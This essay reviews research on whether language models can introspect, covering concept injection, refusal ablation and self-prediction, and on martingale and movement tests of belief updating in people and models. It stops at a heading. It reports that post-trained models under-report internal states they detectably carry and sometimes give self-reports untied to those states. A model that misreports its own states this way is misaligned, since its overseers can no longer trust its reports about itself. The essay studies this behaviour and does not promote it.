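In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, one of two studies that have looked for the mechanism, Macar and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B and traced how the network produced its answer. They examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separately trained tool picks out of the activations. By default, features that they call gates promote the answer "No". Soon after the injection, other features respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to report it. Different concepts activate different features, but these suppress the same gates. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers supply the concept's name, which helps explain how a model can detect an injection but misidentify the concept.

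Macar and colleagues also found that the ability depends on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how often three versions of Gemma reported an injection.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | With an injection | Without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

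As the last column shows, the first version reported injections about equally often whether or not there were any, so its results are not as good as the other columns suggest. Using the checkpoints of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, Macar and colleagues traced the change to preference training, which presents pairs of answers and teaches the model to favor the better one. In a controlled comparison, the rate of correct detections was 14.4 percentage points above the rate of false alarms after this training, but 13.5 points below it after training on the better answers alone. The subject of the training data made little difference.

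Post-training also appears to make models report less than they could. For the last row of the table, Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-related direction from the model's activations because they suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts. The share of injections that the model reported and named correctly rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. A model that answers "no" may therefore still have the relevant information.

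Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that can be scored without a second model as a judge. They listed ten candidate words in the prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". The prompt was the same with and without an injection. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the answer could not depend on anything the model had already written.

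The table gives averages over six ways of labeling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These rates are high partly because Zou and colleagues first screened the concepts and kept the 300 that each model located most accurately. The rates also vary a lot with the labels. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of the trials without an injection.

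Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from one token's position to another. In each model, a group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it gave. To separate the two roles, they copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. When they reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, the model tended to stop reporting positions, even if the later heads still carried the information.

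### Correct reports that bypass the state

Changing a model's activations can make it report one of its states correctly without having read that state. In a 2025 post, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett called this causal bypassing. Suppose a drug makes the mechanic surer that the alternator has failed and also, by a separate route, makes her say "I'm surer now". Her report is true, but she would have said the same thing even if the drug had not changed her confidence.

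The simplest bypass is a general bias toward answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests small models for this by injecting a concept at the usual strength and asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Stronger injections changed the size of the bias but not the models' real sensitivity to what had happened. Zou and colleagues report that Hahami and colleagues also traced part of the effect in yes-or-no tests to such a bias. Lindsey found no such bias in Claude, so its importance probably depends on the model.

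A push toward "yes" can't explain how a model picks which of ten positions to report, or which number in a shuffled list stands for the injected concept. Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations, as it would if some concepts just resembled "yes". If it did, adding a pattern and subtracting it should not both trigger a detection. But for 23.3 percent of pairs drawn from the concepts that the model detected best, adding the difference between the two concepts' patterns and subtracting it both triggered a detection.

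These controls rule out some, but not all, of the ways an intervention could affect a model's report other than through the state it describes. The problem becomes more serious when researchers train models to report on themselves.

### What an outsider could work out from the input

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that much of the evidence doesn't even establish privileged access. For introspection, the paper also requires second-order computation, which is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion. The model must use a representation of its own states, just as some computer programs can obtain descriptions of the values they are working with. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size would detect many interventions without representing anything about itself.

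They first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who ran a model on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An and colleagues used a probe to reduce the model's activations for each sentence to a single number, then labeled the sentence according to whether that number was high or low. In a new run, they showed the model some of the labeled sentences and asked it to label others. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

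But they had trained the probe to separate right from wrong conduct, so anyone who can tell right from wrong could guess most of the labels. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels and trained a new probe on them. This probe still computed a definite quantity from the activations, but that quantity no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. In a version of the experiment without moral labels, classifiers that saw only the words, before the network processed them, matched or beat the model.

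The shuffled version is a severe test. A model that fails to report an arbitrary quantity may still be able to report a meaningful one, just as a person may know her own credence very well but be unable to report an arbitrary feature of her brain activity. The result does show that success with the original labels is not evidence of privileged access.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment about beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The experiment gave models prompts that contradicted something they had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strong each belief was inside the network, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. The two models that Singh and colleagues re-examined were right 42 to 54 percent of the time. Simple classifiers that received only the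 words "France" and "Rome", without the false claim or any sign of a conflict, were right 50 to 57 percent of the time. The models could therefore have done as well by using the words alone, but the comparison doesn't show that they did, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30 in their prompts.

Concept injection avoids this problem, since the prompt contains no trace of the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, every trial with an injection also has something unusual about it. They therefore added trials that left the activations unchanged but began with a statement that the model was obsessed with the concept. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called these trials injections. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama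 performed near chance and leaned toward "injection", while Qwen strongly preferred "nothing".

This suggests that the models responded to something odd in general. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models can't introspect, and note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an oddity can be introspection if the detection meets Lindsey's criteria and the oddity is in the model's activations. In one control, they put the concept word in the list of ten instead of injecting the concept, and the models rarely reported its position. In another, they injected random patterns of the same size, and the models located them less often than chance would predict. So neither an odd word in the text nor the size of a disturbance alone explains the result, although a single word is a much weaker manipulation than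 a statement that the model is obsessed with something.

Aoki and colleagues applied the privileged-access requirement to control over internal states. They had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and used a probe to score the activations during each repetition. The models had to raise the score without being told what it measured. Since the text never changed, they could do this only by changing their activations while writing the same sentence. Some settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. Lindsey had found that, while writing something else, Claude models represent a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but the prompt in that experiment named the word.

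### Models that predict their own behavior

A more direct test of privileged access compares a model with observers, as Morris and colleagues did with people. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models on Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks. A model had to predict a particular word in its reply, predict which option it would choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, identify which of several similar questions had led to one of its replies, and guess a secret word from clues it had written earlier. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't produce the behavior first and read the answer from it.

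Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This study predates the critique by Singh and colleagues but bears on their first condition, because every predictor had the same input, so the difference must come from something else.

However, Naphade and colleagues did not train the other models on the target's past answers. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues were harder to beat because they had seen every choice the person made. A model could also predict itself by starting to work out its reply and reporting where this leads, as Singh and colleagues point out about an earlier self-prediction study by Binder and colleagues. Such a model would have privileged access to its own behavior without representing anything about its states. The transparency theory describes people's knowledge of their own beliefs in a similar way.

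### Reports in numbers

A graded answer can contain information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models while they processed ordinary test questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed and how confident they were. Ferrara scored the reports by the probability that a model reports change more strongly in a run with an alteration than in a run without one, counting ties as half. The largest set of tests, 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, gave a score of 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5.

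The models' activations contained information about whether they had been altered. A probe trained on activations from the altered layer correctly classified 95.8 percent of new cases as altered or unaltered for Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0 percent for Mistral 7B. In later layers, it made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report such alterations. It was right on all 200 test runs, which shows that the scoring method could detect a model that succeeds.

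The original Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether anything had changed on every trial that Ferrara could score. But it was less confident in this answer when there had been an alteration. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647, which is far from reliable, and Ferrara describes this signal in only one of the eight models.

The evidence that the yes-or-no reports fail is strongest for the two models with thousands of runs. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, partly because some models often failed to answer in the required format. It also covered only one layer. Lindsey's and Macar's results depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection, so a model that fails at one layer might succeed at another. Ferrara's alterations also had no meaning that a model could name. Ferrara's results therefore don't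 contradict the successes with injected concepts, but they show that a model can carry a clear trace of a change and not report it. This gap also matters for studies in which probes predict errors better than stated confidence does.

The wording of a question can also be a problem if asking it changes the model's state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied models' ratings of four mood-like states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models. After every turn they asked the model to rate a state from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so that it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They also used a probe to measure each state over the model's last reply before the question and as the model began to answer.

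Where rating and probe were positively and significantly related, the probe explained on average 2.0 percent of the variance in the ratings when read before the question and 13.6 percent when read after it. The question moved the typical probe reading by about 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point in the normal conversation, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell.

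The ratings depended at least partly on the models' activations. When Martorell and Bianchi shifted activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state, rather than to one of the other three, in only 9 of the 32. Larger models did no better on this measure or on the link with the earlier reading.

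If asking about probability has the same effect, the question would partly produce the credence that the model reports, and comparing two reports would be a poor way to tell how the credence changed between them. But Martorell and Bianchi did not test credences, and confidence may be easier to report, since Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence draws on activations from just after the answer.

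### What training does to self-reports

Researchers can also train a state into a model, so that they know its true value. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. A character might care a great deal about a hotel's noise level and little about its age. The training data included only choices between two options, not the weight given to each attribute. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, much as Morris and colleagues asked people about homes. Because the weights were random, the models could not infer them from common sense about hotels. The models reported the weights fairly accurately, and further training on such reports improved their accuracy.

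Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with the Qwen3 models and tracked how the reports developed during training. They trained one model on the choices of 100 characters, each with five attributes, and never on self-reports. The model made its choices and its reports in separate conversations, so it could not infer its weights from its earlier answers. It learned to choose according to the intended weights well before it could accurately report how it was choosing. After 1,000 steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its choices and its reports was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

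This late improvement appeared only in the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned the choices well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. When the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate. They suggest that the preferences must be located early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to put them into words.

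To find out whether the accurate reports were also grounded, they built 32 pairs of models that made almost the same choices, with only one model in each pair giving accurate reports. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the full effect.

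This is the best evidence here against causal bypassing, because the reports and the choices depend partly on the same components. But the two groups overlap, so the method can't certify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", right about itself for the wrong reason. The results also concern lasting preferences, and Singh and colleagues note that models in Plunkett's experiments may report stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring what happens as they choose. The same doubt arose about people who already knew they hated small homes.

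Training a model to report its own states can make the reports accurate without making them depend on those states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training on correct reports led models to rely on signals that accompany the state. For example, if a model is usually less confident about long questions, training it to report its confidence might teach it to report question length. Tang and colleagues instead changed the internal value and trained the model to report the changed value, which breaks the link with such signals. This made reports of both naturally occurring and injected values more accurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data.

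Some evidence suggests that a model is better placed than others to learn about itself. According to Atkinson and colleagues, a 2025 study by Li and co-authors found that a model needs much less training data to learn to explain its own computations than another model's. This advantage in learning doesn't show that a model explains itself correctly without that training.

### Reports of a change in credence

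No model in these studies was asked how much its credence in a proposition had changed. The questions were about injected concepts, altered activations, moods, preferences and future choices. The Paris and Rome experiment comes closest to a report on the strength of a belief, but it concerns two conflicting beliefs at a single time, and the words alone were enough to predict the labels. Ferrara asked models whether their computation had changed, but not whether the change had made some answer seem more or less likely to them.

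One of Naphade and colleagues' tasks involves a difference between an earlier and a later view. For each ethical dilemma, they ran a model ten times with reasoning to estimate the probability that it would choose each option. They then compared these probabilities with the model's immediate choices and with its predictions of what it would choose after reasoning, both made without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its later choices than its immediate choices were. If the immediate choices and predictions had been credences, the model would have violated Reflection.

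However, they were probabilities of choosing an action, and the result may not reflect self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They suggest that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis, much as written reasoning would. If so, the prediction comes closer to the later choice because the model has considered the dilemma more fully, rather than because it knows how its view will change.

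## Testing updates from stated probabilities alone

Even if nobody can look inside an agent or trust its account of itself, others may have a record of the probabilities it stated over time. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.35, then 0.54, 0.78 and 0.44. An outsider who doesn't know the evidence behind these numbers can't fault any single change, but can still test many such series together.

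Most of these tests rely on the martingale property. A series of credences has it if, whatever the credences so far have been, the average value of the next one equals the current one:

E[next credence | credences so far] = current credence.

If a Bayesian had credence 0.60 today but her expected credence for tomorrow were 0.70, she would already have grounds for 0.70 today. Reflection states the same requirement from the agent's own point of view. It allows large changes, including ones that will probably go in a particular direction. Someone with credence 0.90 who is about to learn the truth will probably rise to 1, but she has a one-in-ten chance of falling to 0, so her expected credence is still 0.90.

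Sometimes a violation is predictable before anyone collects data. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines Nathan, an American with no political opinions, who is 50 percent confident that abortion is wrong and 50 percent confident that guns increase safety. Nathan treats the two questions as unrelated, so his credence that the claims are both true or both false is 0.50. But he is about to become politically engaged, and he knows that most engaged people accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he thinks he has at least a 40 percent chance of becoming at least 70 percent confident that both are true, and the same chance of becoming that confident that both are false. His expected future credence that they are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is higher than his current 0.50. Nathan could avoid the violation by seeing a link between the two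 questions from the start, but Dorst argues that most people in his position would still violate the property for some claim.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test that needs only the stated probabilities. They compare two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. A step from p to q adds (q − p)².
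- Uncertainty at credence p is p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1.

For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p).

If the probabilities form a martingale, q − p averages zero given p. The right-hand side therefore averages zero too, as does its sum over any number of steps.

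The right-hand side also shows which errors the test detects. If p is above 0.5, 1 − 2p is negative, and the product is positive when the credence falls. Excess movement therefore means that credences tend to drift toward 0.5, and a shortage means they tend to drift away from it.

If p is exactly 0.5, the product is zero for any q, so a single step from 0.5 always passes, however wrong it is. For example, a thousand forecasters who all moved from 0.50 to 0.75 would pass this test, even though they would plainly violate the martingale property.

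### An agent that counts its evidence twice

Suppose a mechanic starts with a probability of 0.50 that a part has failed, and half of such parts have. She runs two independent checks, each of which is right 80 percent of the time. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 4, for or against a failure. The probability that the two checks agree is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If she is a Bayesian, the first check takes her probability to 0.80 or 0.20, a movement of 0.09. If the second check agrees, her probability goes to 0.94 or 0.06, which adds about 0.020. If it disagrees, her probability returns to 0.50, which adds 0.09. Her expected movement is 0.09 + 0.68 × 0.020 + 0.32 × 0.09, or about 0.132. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 and ends, on average, at about 0.118, so it also falls by about 0.132.

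Suppose she counts each result twice and multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4. The table also includes a mechanic who gives each result too little weight and multiplies the odds by 2.

| | Credence after one check indicating failure | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (factor of 4) | 0.80 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Counts each result twice (factor of 16) | 0.94 | 0.259 | 0.167 |
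| Gives each result too little weight (factor of 2) | 0.67 | 0.049 | 0.061 |

The double counter's first step, from 0.50 to 0.94, is badly wrong, but it adds nothing to the excess, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.195. All of the excess comes from the second check. Her credence before that check is 0.94 when it should be 0.80, so the second check disagrees with the first more often than she expects, and her credence afterward averages only 0.84. An outsider who knew nothing about the checks could learn to predict this drop from many such series.

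An outsider who later learns whether the part had failed can add a 1 or a 0 to the end of the series, which helps test steps from 0.5. A double counter who runs only one check and stops at 0.94 passes on her stated probabilities alone, but adding the outcomes reveals her error, because only 80 percent of the parts she puts at 0.94 turn out to have failed.

### How much data the test needs

An extreme series can be suspicious on its own. A Bayesian who starts at 0.50 can expect a total movement of at most 0.25. Because movement is never negative, the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 5 percent. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5 percent limit holds for a cutoff of about 2.07, and they suspect from numerical work that the lowest valid cutoff is near 1.31. A swing from 0.05 to 0.95 has a movement of 0.81, so three such swings are enough to reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis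 that the series came from a Bayesian who started at 0.50.

Too little movement in a single series is never suspicious. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next 100 days, and he has a one-half chance of avoiding one. If he makes no gaffe, a Bayesian observer's credence that he will win rises from 0.50 to 1 in tiny steps whose squares add up to less than 0.003, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25. The average movement reaches the required level only when it includes the other half of such campaigns, in which a gaffe sends her credence to 0 at once.

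Researchers therefore average over many series, which may concern different questions. For the usual statistical approximations to hold, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the data. They also compared their test with autocorrelation tests, which check whether one change in credence predicts the next. In simulations with 100 series from an agent that slightly overreacts to evidence, the movement test detected the error 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the best autocorrelation test. They don't claim that their test is better for every kind of error. Autocorrelation tests might more easily catch an agent that overreacts and then corrects itself one step later.

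Whether beliefs move too much or too little narrows down the possible errors but doesn't identify which one occurred. In their models, overreaction to new evidence and base-rate neglect, the tendency to give one's earlier credence too little weight, both produce too much movement. Underreaction and confirmation bias usually produce too little.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, adding the true outcome to the end of each series of forecasts. Movement was 1.20 times the fall in uncertainty. The excess was partly a trait of the individual forecasters. Among those who made more forecasts than average, a person's excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half.

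The baseball website FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its estimates erred slightly in the other direction, moving too little: over 11,753 games, movement was 0.93 times the fall in uncertainty. The algorithm apparently uses how often teams won from similar situations in past games. This can break the martingale property because it doesn't account for how the game reached its present state. In Augenblick and Rabin's illustration, a team always wins after leading 2–0 but wins only 75 percent of the time when leading 2–1. If a 2–0 lead becomes 2–1, the algorithm's estimate drops from certainty to 0.75, although the team is still certain to win.

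Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came closest to passing the test. Across more than 7 million prices from sporting events, the ratio was 1.046, and it fell to 1.012 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Both figures assume that a market price can be treated as one person's credence. An overall ratio near 1 can also hide errors that cancel out. *Movement and Uncertainty Resolution in Beliefs*, a USC CESR talk abstract on the same test, reports that, excluding very rapid changes, Betfair prices move too much at the start of sporting events and too little toward the end.

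### Noise in the reports

People may update correctly but report their credences inexactly. Suppose someone's credence is 0.80 but she reports 0.90. Her next report will probably be lower, which looks like a drift back toward 0.5. If the errors are random, unrelated to each other and average zero, they add 2σ² to the expected excess of each step, where σ² is the variance of the error in the earlier report.

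This amount is small for occasional reports. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the ratio rose only to 1.08 even when reports of a true credence of 0.50 could easily range from 0.40 to 0.60. Errors at a credence of 0.50 would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 to explain the human forecasters' ratio of 1.20, and Augenblick and Rabin consider errors that large implausible. Rounding could raise or lower the ratio, but its effects were mostly small.

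But the excess builds up with every report. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, each step adds 0.005, so 50 steps add 0.25, which is as much as a Bayesian who starts at 0.50 should move in total. Asking more often therefore makes noise more harmful, and a language model that samples its stated number afresh each time could fail the test for this reason alone. Whether this variation should count as noise depends on what we take the model's credence to be. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if the belief itself fluctuates at random, the agent really isn't Bayesian.

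### Wage expectations

The largest excess movement comes from a survey of American households by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Every four months, it asks people to divide 100 percent among six wage ranges according to how likely each is to contain the best job offer they might get in the next four months. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) analyzed the answers of 2,456 people who had taken part at least twice, adding up movement and uncertainty over the six ranges. On average, movement was 0.936 and uncertainty fell by 0.181, so beliefs moved 518 percent as much as they should have. Whether people had received an offer or were looking for a job made little difference.

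Merging the six ranges into two, to check whether the number of ranges had inflated the figure, gave a ratio of 5.66. Brown and Chan also simulated how much noise would be needed to explain the results if everyone were Bayesian. People would have had to misstate their first answers by a total of 116 percentage points across the six ranges. For example, someone who believed that one range had a probability of 70 percent would have had to write 12 percent and spread the other 58 points over the rest. Brown and Chan conclude that noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their simulation gives everyone errors of the same typical size, and they note that the average error needed would be smaller if some people were much less careful than others.

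More seriously, the two answers cover different periods. The second covers the four months after the second survey, so the test is valid only if a person's wage prospects stay the same throughout. Brown and Chan found no significant change in reported offers, but they could check this only for the group as a whole. They also had to estimate part of the data, because the survey sets the six ranges around each person's latest guess. To compare the two answers, they fitted a smooth curve to the second and read off the probabilities for the original ranges.

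Much of the excess came from people who abandoned their first answer altogether. In 22 to 37 percent of the observations, depending on the cutoff for "likely", at least one wage range went from zero probability to likely.

### Failing the test with a wrong starting point

A Bayesian can fail the movement test without making any mistake in updating. In Brown and Chan's example, an agent has credence 0.70 in a claim and then learns the truth. She expects her credence afterward to average 0.70. But if such claims are true only half the time, an observer of many cases finds that it averages 0.50. Her movement then averages 0.29, which is more than the 0.21 drop in her uncertainty. Movement can also be smaller than the drop in uncertainty. If she starts at 0.60 and such claims are true 90 percent of the time, her movement averages 0.18 and her uncertainty falls by 0.24.

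Her credences are a martingale under her own probabilities, but the outsider averages over what actually happens. The outsider is therefore jointly testing whether she updates correctly and whether her expectations match the true frequencies. A Bayesian who believes that each check is right 94 percent of the time, rather than 80, would multiply the odds by 16, as the double counter does, and would state exactly the same numbers. This Bayesian expects the second check to agree with the first 89 percent of the time, but it agrees only 68 percent of the time. The series of stated probabilities therefore can't show whether an agent made an error in arithmetic or was wrong about the equipment.

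Molavi (2024), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves how far this excuse can stretch. The setting favors the outsider, who sees the exact credences of a very large group of people before and after each receives some evidence. They all start with the same credences and update in the same way. The outsider doesn't know what evidence they expected. Molavi shows that the credences are consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if there is some fixed number c such that, for every event,

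average credence afterward ≤ c × credence before.

For a question with finitely many possible answers, a group's credences are consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if nobody ends up giving positive credence to an answer that had a credence of exactly zero. So if every answer starts with a positive credence, no later credences can refute the claim that the group is Bayesian.

A group can follow Bayes' rule perfectly even if everyone starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.90, which seems to violate the martingale property. Suppose they all thought there was an even chance of evidence that would take them to 0.90 and of evidence that would take them to 0.10. These average 0.50, as they should. Everyone then happened to receive the first kind, so their only mistake was about which evidence to expect. Molavi's proof explains the observed credences in the same way, by adding a possible piece of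 evidence that the group expected but never received.

Molavi attributes earlier results that seemed to make Bayesian updating easier to refute to extra assumptions. If people know the true distribution of the evidence, their average credence afterward must equal the credence they started with. A weaker assumption lets them be wrong about how likely each kind of evidence is, as long as they expect only the kinds that actually occur. Their starting credence then need only lie between the lowest and highest credences they end up with. A group whose members all go from 0.50 to 0.90 fails both conditions. If some had ended at 0.10, the group could have met the weaker one.

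Some patterns can still be ruled out. In *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi adds that when a quantity has no upper limit, later credences can't give disproportionately more weight to extreme values than the starting credences did. A credence of exactly zero can also never rise. The wage survey seems to contain many credences that rise from zero, but Brown and Chan take a written zero to mean "unlikely" rather than "impossible", and on that reading Molavi's condition would not rule them out.

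Molavi concludes that testing Bayesian updating may be infeasible in many settings. The movement test is still useful, because an agent whose changes of mind are predictable has something wrong with its updating or its expectations, and either may be worth correcting. An experimenter can also make mistaken expectations a less likely explanation by telling the agent how reliable the evidence is, though the agent may not believe the experimenter.

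### Why calibration is a different test

Calibration compares each stated probability with the outcome and does not measure how the probabilities in a series relate to each other. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of an agent that forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence. Suppose the mechanic runs 20 checks, each right 80 percent of the time, and after each one reports 0.80 or 0.20 based only on that result. She is perfectly calibrated, because the part has failed in 80 percent of the cases when she says 0.80. But every check after the first adds 0.115 of movement on average without reducing uncertainty, so she fails the movement test by a wide margin. FanGraphs is a milder real case, since its estimates move too little but Augenblick and Rabin still describe them as well calibrated.

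An agent can also pass the movement test and be badly calibrated. Suppose 30 percent of cars have a failed alternator, and a mechanic is looking at the warning lamp of the wrong car. She updates correctly on what she sees, so her credence goes from 0.30 to 0.63 if that lamp is lit and to 0.10 if it is dark. Her credence averages 0.30 across cars, so her stated probabilities form a martingale. Yet only 30 percent of the cars she puts at 0.63 have a failed alternator, because the lamp she sees is unrelated to their condition.

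Adding the true outcomes to the series would expose her, because the last step would then compare her final credence with what happened. With outcomes included, the movement test therefore partly checks calibration. The human forecasters' ratio of 1.20 comes from data that include outcomes, so some of the excess might reflect overconfident final forecasts. However, the ratio rose to 1.32 when Augenblick and Rabin left the outcomes out.

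Neither test shows how the numbers were produced. Brown and Chan describe a rule, from earlier work by Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, under which an agent moves only part of the way from its old credence to the one Bayes' rule requires. A mechanic who always goes halfway would move from 0.30 to 0.47 if the lamp on the right car is lit and to 0.20 if it is dark. Her expected credence is still 0.30, so she passes the movement test when it is run without the outcomes, although she never updates correctly. A mechanic who copies each number from a careful colleague's notepad would pass both tests, whatever reasons she gave for her changes of mind.

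## How language models' stated probabilities change with evidence

A language model can answer thousands of questions and give a probability at every stage. Tests of updating need long records of these probabilities, which researchers can collect much faster from models than from people. Researchers can also ask the model how strong it considers a piece of evidence, which the probabilities alone don't show.

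### Predicting a change of mind from the starting belief

If a model's beliefs have the martingale property, nobody can predict how they will change as it reasons by looking at where they started. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting a straight line through many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, high and low starting beliefs change by the same amount on average. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Suppose a model starts at 0.60 on one question and 0.40 on another. With a score of 0.10 per step of reasoning, the expected gap grows from 0.20 to 0.22 after one step and to about 0.32 after five. The score does not include the constant, so it does not detect drift that affects all beliefs equally.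 A model that raised every belief by 0.10 would score zero, although its changes would be fully predictable.

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasts of real events, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The table shows the score per step when the models reasoned in a chain of thought without special instructions. Every value except GPT-4o's score on forecasts differs significantly from zero.

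| Model | Event forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Across all prompts, 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought scores were positive. Telling the models to doubt their first opinion barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated the question instead of one reasoning alone, none of the scores on forecasts differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 on paper acceptance did. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others. Most leading models now work this way, but He and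 colleagues did not study such models systematically.

A positive score can also come from good reasoning that corrects an overly cautious start. If a model first gives 0.60 to claims that are true 80 percent of the time and 0.40 to claims that are true 20 percent of the time, good reasoning should move its beliefs away from 0.50. To check whether entrenchment does harm, He and colleagues compared the scores with forecasting accuracy. Combinations of model and prompt with scores near zero did slightly better than someone who always answers 0.50, while those with scores around 0.04 did worse. A cautious start is therefore an unlikely explanation for the positive scores in forecasting. The link between score and accuracy is a correlation across combinations that may differ in other ways, though He and colleagues describe it as causal. They did not find it for paper acceptance.

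The more serious problem is that the models never stated these probabilities. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and assigned a probability after every step, under instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. It was supposed to consider only the steps so far, but it could see the whole chain. Suppose a belief starts at 0.50 and is equally likely to end at 0.70 or 0.30. A judge who has seen the ending might put the start at 0.52 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. The higher start would then always come before a rise, so the score would be positive even though the model had no tendency to entrench. Random errors in the starting values would instead lower the score.

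He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But these judges did the same task in the same way, so they could have made the same mistake.

### Checking a model against its own numbers

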